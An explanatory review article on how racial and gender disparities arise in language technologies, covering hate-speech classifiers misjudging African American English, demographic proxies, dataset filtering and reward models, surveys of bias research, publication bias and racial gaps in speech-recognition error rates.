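# Gender and racial disparities in language technologies, and how dataset creation entrenches them

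## What is a disparity in a language technology, and how is a language dataset made?

A language technology is a computer system that takes in or produces human language. Examples include speech recognisers, machine translators, programs that sort messages into offensive and harmless, and the language models behind chatbots. A disparity is a measured difference between groups of people in how well such a system works for them, or in how it describes or judges them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example. It tested pairs of sentences on Perspective, a tool from the Alphabet company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, "his ass" here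 just means "him", and AAE speakers don't find the sentence toxic.

A score becomes a flag only when somebody sets a threshold, a step that Ghimire (2025) turned into a slider for teaching purposes in *How AI Fails*. At any threshold between 7% and 94%, the AAE sentence goes to the moderators, while the equivalent sentence in Mainstream US English, the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard, stays up. The scores date from 2019 and don't show how Perspective or its successors would rate the sentence now, but the explanation is less dated. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that moderation systems still decide from vocabulary and surface form, when what matters is a message's effect on the person who receives it.

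### Errors, allocation and portrayal

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of the field, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers have used "racial bias" to describe quite different things, including word representations that place African American names near unpleasant words and classifiers that rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive. The names belong to people a text is about, whereas the classifiers disadvantage the people who wrote the posts. It helps to ask exactly what the system does differently.

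A language technology may make more errors for one group than for another. A speech recogniser that gets more words wrong when the speaker is Black has this kind of disparity, and so does a classifier with a higher false positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) on posts in African American English (AAE). Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call the result a quality-of-service harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists its effects on the user as a feeling of alienation, extra work to make the technology function, and the loss of the service itself. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines fairness here as performance that is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". Because this definition allows for justified differences, measuring a gap is not enough to show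 that it is unfair.

A system may also allocate something differently across groups, usually jobs, loans, housing or school places. For example, a program that ranks job applications might put the same application ten places lower when the name at the top changes. The harm lies in what happens to people afterwards, which a researcher with a test set rarely sees and has to infer from the ranking.

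A system can also portray one group differently from another, as when a language model asked for hospital stories keeps making the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man. Leaving a group out altogether is also a disparity. These are harms even if nobody loses a job because of them, and Blodgett and colleagues criticise papers that justify studying stereotypes only by imagined effects on hiring that the researchers never measured.

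These categories overlap. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance under portrayal, while Ziems and colleagues treat them as a separate category. The sentence about "his ass" fits every category because the tool makes an error, a platform that acts on the score excludes the writer from the conversation, and ordinary Black speech gets marked as offensive. Still, evidence for one kind of disparity is not evidence for another. A speech recogniser that makes more errors for some speakers is a nuisance when it transcribes a shopping list, but the same error rate can lose someone a job when an employer uses the software to screen application videos.

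### Whose race, and which gender?

To measure a difference between groups, researchers need to know who belongs to each group, and they seldom do. Text from the web isn't labelled with its author's race or gender. Organisations that could ask people are often not allowed to, or get no answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which originally tried to prevent discrimination by restricting lenders' collection of such data. France collects no racial statistics.

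Asking people their race does not settle everything either, since "race" covers several things that can differ for the same person. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the race a person identifies with, the race other people perceive, and the race the person believes others perceive. Inferred race is an estimate that a researcher or program makes from indirect evidence. The categories also depend on who defines them. The US census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity, yet surveys suggest that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. Field and colleagues conclude that no "ground truth" label exists. Which version a study needs depends on its question. A study of whether a dictation app works for Black customers needs the race customers identify with, while a study of discrimination by listeners on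 the telephone needs the race the listeners perceive.

Similarly, gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender, while perceived gender is what others take the person to be, which varies with what they can observe. Dong and Wang imagine a woman called Alex whom people take for a man when they read her name and for a woman when they meet her. A study of how employers treat her application should measure the gender they infer from her name, while a study of how they treat her in the interview should measure the gender they infer from her appearance.

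Grammatical gender is a property of words and is only loosely tied to a person's gender. The German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is grammatically neuter. Grammatical gender matters for language technology because some languages require a choice that English does not. A translator that turns "the doctor" into Spanish must write *el doctor* or *la doctora*, even if the English text doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

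### What a proxy can and cannot show

When information about people's race or gender is missing, researchers use a demographic proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. First names are a common choice. They suit experiments well because a researcher can change only the name in a text and see whether the output changes. The researcher doesn't have to guess anyone's identity, because the name only has to be one that readers (or the model) associate with a group.

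A name can signal more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, describes names as combining signals of race, social status and familiarity. If a model treats Lakisha worse than Emily, it may be reacting to race, to an assumption about class, or to how rarely the name appears in text. Separating these explanations would require names that suggest different races but the same status. What a name signals also varies by place and time. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) notes that Italian parents give the name Andrea to boys and German parents give it to girls, and Field and colleagues add that Black and white American children did not have distinctly different names before the 1970s.

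Using names to infer real people's gender or race is much less reliable. If a tool correctly rates the name Miaoran as 60% likely to be female, labeling every Miaoran a woman makes 40 in every 100 labels wrong. Excluding every Miaoran instead removes a group of people who are mostly Chinese from the study. Gautam and colleagues also warn that errors are far more common for Black and Filipino people than for white people, and nearly universal for non-binary people, since most tools offer only two gender categories.

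For race, a common method adds an address. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. It produces a probability for each borrower. Across many thousands of loans, these probabilities can help show whether one group pays more, and an American regulator used them this way for car loans in 2013. They are a poor basis for saying anything about a particular borrower.

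Researchers disagree about whether anyone should infer people's gender or race from their names. Gautam and colleagues hold that an inclusive analysis has to stop doing so. Dong and Wang agree that predicting gender is illegitimate, because it overrides people's authority over their own identity, but argue that the resulting measurement can still be valid. People who harass women in the street act on perceived gender, so a count based on perceived gender can capture that kind of sexism, though not discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. Dong and Wang would allow the practice only for totals, and only where no reasonable alternative exists. That seems the better position for auditing, provided auditors write "people with names that readers take for women's" rather than "women".

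The opening example uses dialect as a proxy for race. Sap and colleagues labelled tweets with an older detector that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. The detector was built from 60 million tweets with locations and census data on race. In one part of their work, they counted a tweet as AAE if the estimate was above 80%. This kind of test shows how a system treats a way of writing, but not how it treats Black people who write in Mainstream US English. Because the detector relies on vocabulary, it is also most likely to pick out tweets with the most distinctive words.

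Other researchers put identity words into templates such as "I am a Black woman". This tests how a system handles statements about a group, but members of the group may never use that phrasing. The most direct evidence comes from people who state their own race and agree to share their posts or recordings. These collections are small and leave out people who preferred not to state their race.

### African American English

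Much of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), which other writers call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. Some African Americans grow up with AAE and others use it as a second variety, as the *Survey chapter* in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures explains. Some do not use it at all. It varies from region to region around a shared core. ORAAL, a University of Oregon site on AAE, describes it as just as systematic in structure as other Englishes, which means its speakers follow rules that can be written down.

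In African American English (AAE), an uninflected "be" marks something that happens habitually. The Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures' *Uses of the habitual marker* gives the example "She be telling people she eight", which means that she is always telling people she is eight. A reader who takes "be" for a mistaken "is" misses that she does this habitually.

The same sentence ends with another feature, the absence of "is" or "are", as in "she eight" and "they walking too fast". Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speakers leave out only the present-tense forms "is" and "are", and only where Mainstream US English would allow a contraction. "She's at the library" can therefore become "She at the library". But Mainstream US English doesn't allow "Yes, she is" to be shortened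 to "Yes, she's", so AAE speakers keep the "is" there too. "She at the library" means that she is there now, while "She be at the library" means that she is often there.

The remaining feature is the shortening of consonant groups at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes'" and "cold" like "col'". Speakers do this more before another consonant than before a vowel, and more in a word like "wind" than in "guessed", where the final sound marks the past tense. Mojarad and Tang stress that other varieties, including Standard English, also have this reduction, at different rates. It is therefore a weak marker of who is speaking. A speech recogniser still has to handle it, but it appears in a text classifier's input only when someone spells the word that way.

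### From raw text to a finished system

Developers build a modern language technology by assembling examples and running software that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model, until the model's output fits the examples. Nobody programs it to prefer one language variety over another. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) divide dataset production into curation, collection, annotation and implementation, and observe that human value judgements shape every stage.

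Making a dataset for a language model starts with choosing sources for the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns to predict words. Most developers take much of this text from Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of the open web, and add books and computer code. The crawling software began from a list of addresses, so the archive is not a random sample of the web, and even less of how people talk. Ziems and colleagues describe it as heavy on English and on wikis, news sites and blogs.

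Much of this material is junk, so filtering comes next. Software identifies the language of each page and removes duplicates. A blocklist deletes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the word is doing there. A quality filter scores the documents that are left and keeps those resembling text its makers consider good. In one common design a small language model learns from Wikipedia and then computes each document's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are:

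perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | words before it) )

Here N is the number of words. If the small model typically gives each word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50; at 1 in 500, it is 500. Developers choose a cut-off and discard pages with higher perplexity. This can remove spam, but it can also remove a well-written page in AAE simply because Wikipedia's editors write in a different variety of English.

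During pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software compares this prediction with the word that actually follows, adjusts the model's parameters to make that word slightly more probable, and repeats the step over up to trillions of words. The resulting probabilities depend almost entirely on how often patterns occur in the corpus. If a verb almost always follows "she" in the corpus, the model will assign "She at the library" a low probability. The procedure doesn't distinguish a rare mistake from a regular feature of a language variety that is scarce in the corpus.

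Other systems, and the later training of language models, depend on people to label or write examples. For a classifier, developers write instructions and hire annotators, who label examples as offensive or harmless, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. Perspective's annotators saw no information about who had written the comments. Where annotators mark most comments containing "ass" as toxic, a classifier can match most of those labels by reacting to the word alone, but it will then wrongly mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as toxic. Chatbots are also trained on requests paired with good answers, many of which other language models now write.

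Developers then collect preference data. An annotator, or increasingly another AI model, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by one point, the chance that an annotator prefers it is about 73%. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the plain version, each answer has one score for everybody. If 70% of annotators prefer a formal answer and 30% a relaxed one, the formal answer leads by about 0.85 points, and the training pushes the model towards it for all users, including those who prefer the relaxed one.

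The last step is choosing the tests, although in practice this choice governs much of the earlier work. Developers compare versions of a system on a benchmark, a standard test set, and keep whichever version scores best. Ziems and colleagues report that the makers of the DataComp corpus chose their quality filter because models trained on the filtered text did better on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. If a benchmark contains no AAE, a filter can remove most of the AAE from a corpus without lowering the system's score.

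## What has the research measured, and what has it left out?

Researchers have studied gender in language technology far more than race, and have studied both in only some kinds of system. The evidence comes from surveys in which researchers searched archives and counted relevant papers. They most often used the ACL Anthology, which holds the papers of the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

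Field and colleagues searched the Anthology in late 2020 for papers containing "race", "racial" or "racism" and found 165. They kept 79 after discarding papers that barely dealt with the subject. Of those discarded, 37 treated racism only as a label for abusive messages, and another 30 mentioned race only as motivation, related work or future work.

The survey that found 79 papers on race in the Anthology gives the size of the whole archive as 6,200 papers. This is almost certainly a slip, since it also counts about 3,700 papers from 2019 alone. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, later found more than 38,000 papers in the Anthology from before 2014. The 79 papers are therefore at most about 0.2% of the archive, not the 1.3% that the smaller figure implies.

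Of the 79 papers, 21 deal with abusive language and 20 use language software to study society, for instance to compare how commentators describe Black and white football players. Another 13 examine text representations, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. The rest cover text generation (8), uses in fields such as law, education and health (7), general ethics (6) and basic tasks such as parsing sentences (4). Detecting bias was the main aim of only 22 of the 79.

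Field and colleagues found no papers on race in machine translation, summarisation, question answering or coreference resolution (working out which person a word like "she" refers to). A few months earlier, Blodgett and colleagues had surveyed 146 papers on social bias of any kind. Comparing the two surveys shows where researchers had studied other biases but not race.

| Task | Papers on any social bias (Blodgett and colleagues) | Papers on race (Field and colleagues) |
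|---|---|---|
| Text representations | 54 | 13 |
| Abusive language | 17 | 21 |
| Text generation | 17 | 8 |
| Coreference resolution | 20 | 0 |
| Machine translation | 8 | 0 |

The two surveys sorted papers slightly differently, so only the large contrasts are meaningful. An obvious explanation for the zeros is that pronouns and grammatical endings make gender visible in translation and coreference, whereas race has no such markers. But a translation system could still do worse on a sentence in African American English (AAE), and Field and colleagues found no paper that had tested this. The gap seems to have lasted. Ghosh and Wilson quote a 2024 paper by Huang and Xiong that describes research on bias in translation as "almost exclusively focused on issues of gender biases".

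Where researchers did look at race, they found bias at every stage of building and using a system. Some African American names were too rare in one corpus for researchers to use in a test. Anti-racist activists and crowd workers labelled the same tweets differently. In one competition, 200 programs that rate the emotion in a text had the same training data but showed different amounts of racial bias, although some entrants may have added their own data. Researchers who use a model's word associations to study society can misread them, because the associations match people's opinions less well for race than for gender. Field and colleagues give only a few examples for each stage, and these don't show which stage contributes most to the bias.

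The literature on gender is larger. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers. Stańczak and Augenstein searched the Anthology and two other conferences for work available before June 2021, then added relevant papers cited in that work. They counted 83 publications from 2019 and 107 from 2020. Their search was wider than the one that found 79 papers on race, so comparing the two totals overstates the difference. Ghosh and Wilson offer a fairer comparison because they used a single search for every kind of bias, covering about ten years up to January 2025. Of their 189 papers, 151 dealt with gender and 57 with race or ethnicity. Researchers who studied gender often explained that it was the easiest bias to study, since large datasets with gender labels already existed.

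Stańczak and Augenstein criticise this literature on four counts. Most papers treat gender as binary. Most study English or a few other languages with plenty of data. Developers seldom tested new models for bias before publishing them, GPT-3 being an exception in 2021. The methods for measuring gender bias rest on narrow definitions and lack common baselines, so their results are hard to compare.

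### Who is harmed, and how?

Blodgett and colleagues' main complaint is that authors called some system behaviour "bias" without explaining what was wrong with it, whom it hurt or how. In 16% of the 146 papers, the motivation was vague or missing. Another 32% included papers that treated bias as a technical fault, a correlation that lowers accuracy, with no apparent ethical concern. Even authors with a clear motivation tended to warn of "problematic biases" in hiring or translation without elaborating.

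The usefulness of a measurement depends on which harm the researcher is worried about. If a model's numerical representation of "woman" is closer to "nurse" than to "surgeon", that distance doesn't establish whether a recruiter's software will reject women who apply for surgical posts, or whether readers will keep meeting the stereotype in generated text. Researchers would need to test the software for the first harm and examine the text for the second. Blodgett and colleagues found 30 papers that named the unfair allocation of jobs or other resources as a motivation, but only four with a technique for measuring or reducing it.

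The complaint was widely cited but changed little. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers they reviewed never define bias in words; 61 of these give an example instead, and 94 give a formula. Blodgett and colleagues' survey had more than 1,400 citations by then, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly referred to its advice when defining bias.

Researchers can use a formula to measure how large a difference is, but someone still has to argue that the difference is wrong. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that gives older adults priority for flu jabs. Any formula that compares age groups will show a bias, yet treating everyone alike would be unfair to the people at greatest risk. They conclude that researchers should ask whether a difference is inequitable before trying to remove it. This is reasonable, and most papers on gender and occupation could do it in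 a paragraph.

Researchers now give allocation more attention. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, is an audit of résumé screening that used 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each model. Such audits come closer to the harm, but they use invented applications, so they don't observe it happening to real applicants.

Blodgett and colleagues left out speech, so it needs a separate count. For *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) looked for research on fairness in automatic speech recognition (ASR) for speakers of AAE and similar American varieties. They identified 72 papers and kept 44. Even this small number overstates the amount of research on speech, because it includes papers about text, such as Sap and colleagues' work on hate speech labels.

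Of the 44 papers, 31 come from machine learning and NLP, 11 from human-computer interaction and two from linguistics. Machine learning and NLP researchers mostly count errors. Researchers in human-computer interaction mostly use interviews and diaries to learn how errors affect people, but rarely measure how often errors occur. So researchers who measure the gap seldom work on the same study as those who document its effects. Cunningham and colleagues also found no machine learning or NLP paper in which AAE speakers had helped to define fairness or had led an audit.

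### Two genders, American races and mostly English

Of the 151 gender papers in Ghosh and Wilson's survey, 138 treat gender as strictly male or female, and 114 acknowledge this as a limitation. The usual reason given is that existing datasets have only two labels. Two papers from 2026 also use only two categories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compares the genders that models assign to 15 occupations with official US employment figures, which count only men and women, so the comparison left little room for other categories. *GKnow*, a study of how models store facts and stereotypes about gender, uses two partly because the models it tested rarely produce gender-neutral pronouns, and it acknowledges that this choice helps to erase non-binary people. If models seldom write "they" for a single person, that is itself a disparity, and a study with two categories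 can't measure it.

Research on race relies on American categories. Field and colleagues examined 47 schemes that papers had used to classify people by race. Twenty included only Black and white, and only six used self-reported race. Census categories suit questions about the United States, but researchers have applied them elsewhere without asking whether they fit. *From Minds to Models* (2026), which compares language models' responses across racial groups, uses African American and Native American alongside Asian, European and Indigenous Australian. The paper acknowledges that some of these are census categories, some are continents and one is national, and that models will have been trained on very different amounts of text about each. A difference between "Asian" and "African American" in such a study could come from how broad each label is.

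*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) surveys 106 papers, up to the end of 2024, on bias in languages other than English or in several languages at once. When adapting English tests, teams in Sweden and South Korea judged race a poor fit for their societies and merged it with ethnicity and nationality. Other teams added kinds of bias that the English tests lack, such as those based on caste or family structure.

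The research is no longer confined to English. The 106 papers cover 67 languages, of which Chinese is the most common. But 64% of the tests are in Indo-European languages, and Gamboa and colleagues found none in Hausa or Javanese, which are among the world's 35 most widely spoken languages. All 106 papers study how models portray groups, and none examines who gets a job or a loan. Gamboa and colleagues attribute this gap to the scarcity of systems that make such decisions in most languages.

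### Black women between two literatures

Research that studies race and gender separately can miss people who face discrimination on both grounds. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this argument about American law in 1989. As *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024) summarises it, people tend to think of race discrimination as happening to Black men and sex discrimination as happening to white women, so they overlook Black women in both cases. The study of how such disadvantages combine is called intersectionality.

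Studies that compare error rates by gender or race alone can miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of items from white men, white women and Black men, and on 30% from Black women, with all four groups equal in size. A study of gender finds error rates of 20% for women and 10% for men, and a study of race finds 20% for Black people and 10% for white people. Both find a ten-point gap, but neither shows that only Black women have a higher error rate. Separate averages can also hide a disparity completely. If the rates are 10% for white men and Black women, and 20% for white women and Black men, the average is 15% for each gender and each race, so neither study finds a gap.

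Field and colleagues found that almost all work on race up to 2020 looked at race alone. The exceptions were a few papers on word representations and on which words occur together. Ghosh and Wilson later counted more, finding that 34 of 189 papers considered gender together with race or ethnicity. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still describes discrimination against Black women as understudied.

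Some recent audits examine race and gender together. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gives models the same medical cases while varying the patient's race across four groups and sex across two. Adding these combinations requires little more than computing time when the patients are invented. It is harder with real speakers, because every extra division leaves fewer people in each group. Detecting a difference in the gender gap between Black and white speakers takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an overall gender gap of the same size.

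### Who does the research?

The figures on researchers are less complete than those on papers. Field and colleagues report 2,695 author affiliations for five major NLP conferences in 2018, with 1,114 in North America and five in Africa. For race, they had to use figures on American doctorates in all of computer science. Of the doctorates awarded to US citizens and permanent residents, 14% went to Asian students and fewer than 4% to Black students.

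For *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI, 151 of them on language models and NLP, and found first authors in 52 countries. The first author was in the United States for 48.7% of the papers and in India for 20 papers, or about 3%. The American share was highest in general research on fairness (58.3%), from which researchers in other areas borrow definitions and tests. Shrestha and colleagues counted countries and institutions, so their figures can't show how many authors are Black or how many are women.

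Field and colleagues doubt that racial differences in NLP systems will shrink much unless the people who build the systems change. They point to interest convergence, the theory that people in power act against racism only when it also serves their own interests. In research, this would favour small studies of surface-level bias over work that threatens the way a field operates. They also cite Rankin and Thomas, two scholars of human-computer interaction, who report that colleagues treat Black women's research on race and gender as "doing service" and the same research by white academics as cutting-edge.

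None of this proves that different researchers would have filled the gaps. Field and colleagues warn that representation alone doesn't amount to inclusion, since researchers from Asia are fairly well represented in NLP, yet the field still favours European languages. The Swedish, Korean and Indian examples are better evidence, because researchers who knew those societies chose different categories from those in the American tests.

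### Do researchers who look for racial bias usually find it?

Field and colleagues conclude that studies looking for bias usually find it. They draw this conclusion after a series of examples, each chosen because it identified a bias, and they don't say how many of the 22 papers on detecting bias found none.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 24 peer-reviewed studies from January 2018 to July 2024, of which 22 found some bias. Bias appeared in 15 of the 16 studies that examined gender and in 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. The review notes that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. For the true rate for race or ethnicity to be one in two, nine studies that found no bias would have to be missing. That is a lot compared with 11 published studies, but it could plausibly have happened because a student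 can run this kind of experiment in a week.

Publication bias can also work inside a single paper. An audit may compare several groups on several tasks, and each comparison carries a risk of a false alarm, by convention 5%. With 36 independent comparisons and no real disparity anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 84%

If a team makes 36 comparisons and reports only the one with a striking difference, its calculation is real, but the literature gains a finding of bias without the other 35 results. Small published studies also tend to overstate the size of disparities, because only a large estimate stands out from the noise in a small study, and results that stand out are more likely to be published.

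The choice of tasks adds to this. Researchers first tested tasks where they had reason to expect disparities, such as abusive-language detection, where classifiers react to individual words. A high rate of findings there doesn't show how common disparities are in summarisation or search. The choice could also hide disparities, because racial bias in translation will go unnoticed if nobody tests for it, and a test that uses only names will miss a system that fails on dialect. The claim is probably right about the systems that researchers tested before 2021, but it is a poor guide to how large the disparities were and a worse one to today's models.

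Results from 2026 are mixed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports the finding in its title. In one of its experiments, 19 models labelled pairs of short biographies that differed only in a name. By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested how models rank and rate people, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An earlier test called FairFund had found an advantage of 0.090 points when models gave ratings, while the new audit found an advantage of 0.047 in the same direction. A smaller estimate is what one would expect if publication had favoured the larger one, though chance could also explain it.

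A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a disparity. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* checked whether its method could do so by planting disparities of known size in the data. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a margin of error that included zero. The method was reliable for disparities of about 0.25 or more, and the effects in dispute are smaller. An audit that finds no disparity should therefore state the smallest one it could have detected.

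Reviewers can also look for signs of missing studies by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the large ones, but the plot looks lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. Egger's test measures this lopsidedness statistically. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), a review of education research, used the test and found lopsided results for two of three outcomes. The method needs studies that measure effects on a common scale, which research on bias mostly lacks, as Stańczak and Augenstein complained.

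Statistical checks cannot make up for tasks that nobody tested. To cover those tasks, researchers would have to choose a list of systems and tasks in advance, including translation and summarisation, and publish every result, even those that show no disparity.

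## Does speech recognition make more errors for Black speakers, and for women or men?

Speech recognisers usually make more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans. Poor recordings may account for part of the gap in the best-known study, but the gap also appears in tests without that problem, including some from 2026. Some systems make more errors for women and others for men, and which group has more errors can change with the recordings used.

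Researchers measure these errors with the word error rate (WER). They compare the recogniser's output with a transcript made by a person and count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker of African American English (AAE) says "he be coming home late", meaning that he habitually comes home late, and the recogniser outputs "he became home late". It has substituted "became" for "be" and deleted "coming", which makes two errors in five words, or a WER of 40%. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2020 paper warning that recognisers may mistake "be comin'" for "became" in this way.

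WER can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. It also counts every word equally. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, give the example of a speaker who stumbles and says "on the on the rise". A recogniser that writes "on the rise" has deleted two of the five words, so its WER is again 40%, but the reader loses nothing. "He became home late" has the same WER but loses the meaning.

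### Five commercial systems in 2020

The founding study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed. The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), with interviews in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The white speakers came from Voices of California, with interviews in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

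The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They then matched Black and white snippets on length and on the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, spoken by 73 Black and 42 white people and totalling 19.8 hours. They also tidied the transcripts so that trivial differences wouldn't count as errors. For example, they changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells the word "aks".

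The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The most accurate system therefore made more errors for Black speakers than the least accurate made for white speakers. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is considered unusable, the systems produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

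Black men had the highest word error rate, at 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, white men at 21% and white women at 17%. The difference between men and women was 11 percentage points among Black speakers and 4 among white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Recognisers of that time generally combined a language model with an acoustic model, which maps sounds to possible words. Missing vocabulary didn't appear to be the cause, because about 99% of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in Google's output, and the other systems were similar. The researchers also examined language models. The companies' own models weren't available, so they tested public ones such as GPT-2, which predicted the Black speakers' transcripts better on average (a perplexity of 45, against 55 for white speakers), probably because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer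 different words. GPT-2 still predicted particular AAE constructions less well. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

For the last test, the researchers found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had said the same five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the". Averaged over the five systems, WER was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, which had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

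This is good evidence that sound alone can produce a gap. The test doesn't rule out grammar as another cause, because it only included phrases that a white Californian had also said, which excludes most sentences like "he a pastor". It also doesn't separate differences in voice from differences in recording quality. If the Black speakers had worse microphones, the error rates would have differed even for identical words.

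### How much of the gap comes from the recordings?

Li and colleagues examined this last problem by running Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a later release of CORAAL, whose interviewers had used tape recorders in some places and digital equipment in others. Whisper did worst on Princeville, where the interviews were on tape. Its WER there was 56%, compared with 25% to 27% at two sites in Georgia. The researchers then found a documentary in which Princeville residents give similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the documentary, Whisper's WER was 29%.

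Better recording probably explains much of that improvement, but perhaps not all of it, because a film-maker also chooses interviewees and passages that an audience can follow. Tape alone also did much less damage in Washington, where Whisper's WER was 22% on taped interviews from the late 1960s and 20% on digital ones from the 2010s. Princeville's language differs too. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the other sites, and most of these models predicted Princeville's transcripts least accurately. The poorest recordings and the most distinctive speech therefore come from the same town, and CORAAL alone can't separate their effects.

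Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so they give no figure for how much of the Black–white gap would remain with good recording equipment. The 2020 results allow a rough estimate. Of the three places where the Black speakers lived, only Princeville had taped interviews. The median WER was 38% there, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County, the two white sites. If good equipment had cut Princeville's errors by the same proportion as in the film, its median would have been about 20%. With each place weighted by its number of speakers, the overall gap would then shrink from about 15 points to about 10, leaving two-thirds of it. This estimate treats medians as averages and assumes that better sound would have helped the commercial systems as much as it helped Whisper. Washington provides firmer evidence, because its recordings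 were digital and its median WER was still at least 13 points above those of the white sites.

Rochester's low error rate suggests that the disparity depends more on how people speak than on their race. A linguist counted AAE features in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets and found 0.19 per word in Princeville, 0.09 in Washington and 0.05 in Rochester. Error rates were also highest in Princeville and lowest in Rochester.

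Region is another possible explanation, since the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* by using speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, recorded under the same conditions. In 2022 they tested four commercial systems on 16 people, four from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. Each person read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today".

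| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers is 5 points, much less than in 2020. A smaller gap is expected, since people reading a word list speak carefully and cannot use AAE grammar. The paper describes the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system shows no gap between Black and white speakers.

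Four speakers per group is also very few, because one person whom the systems find difficult can move the average by several points. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate how many speakers a comparison needs:

n > 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

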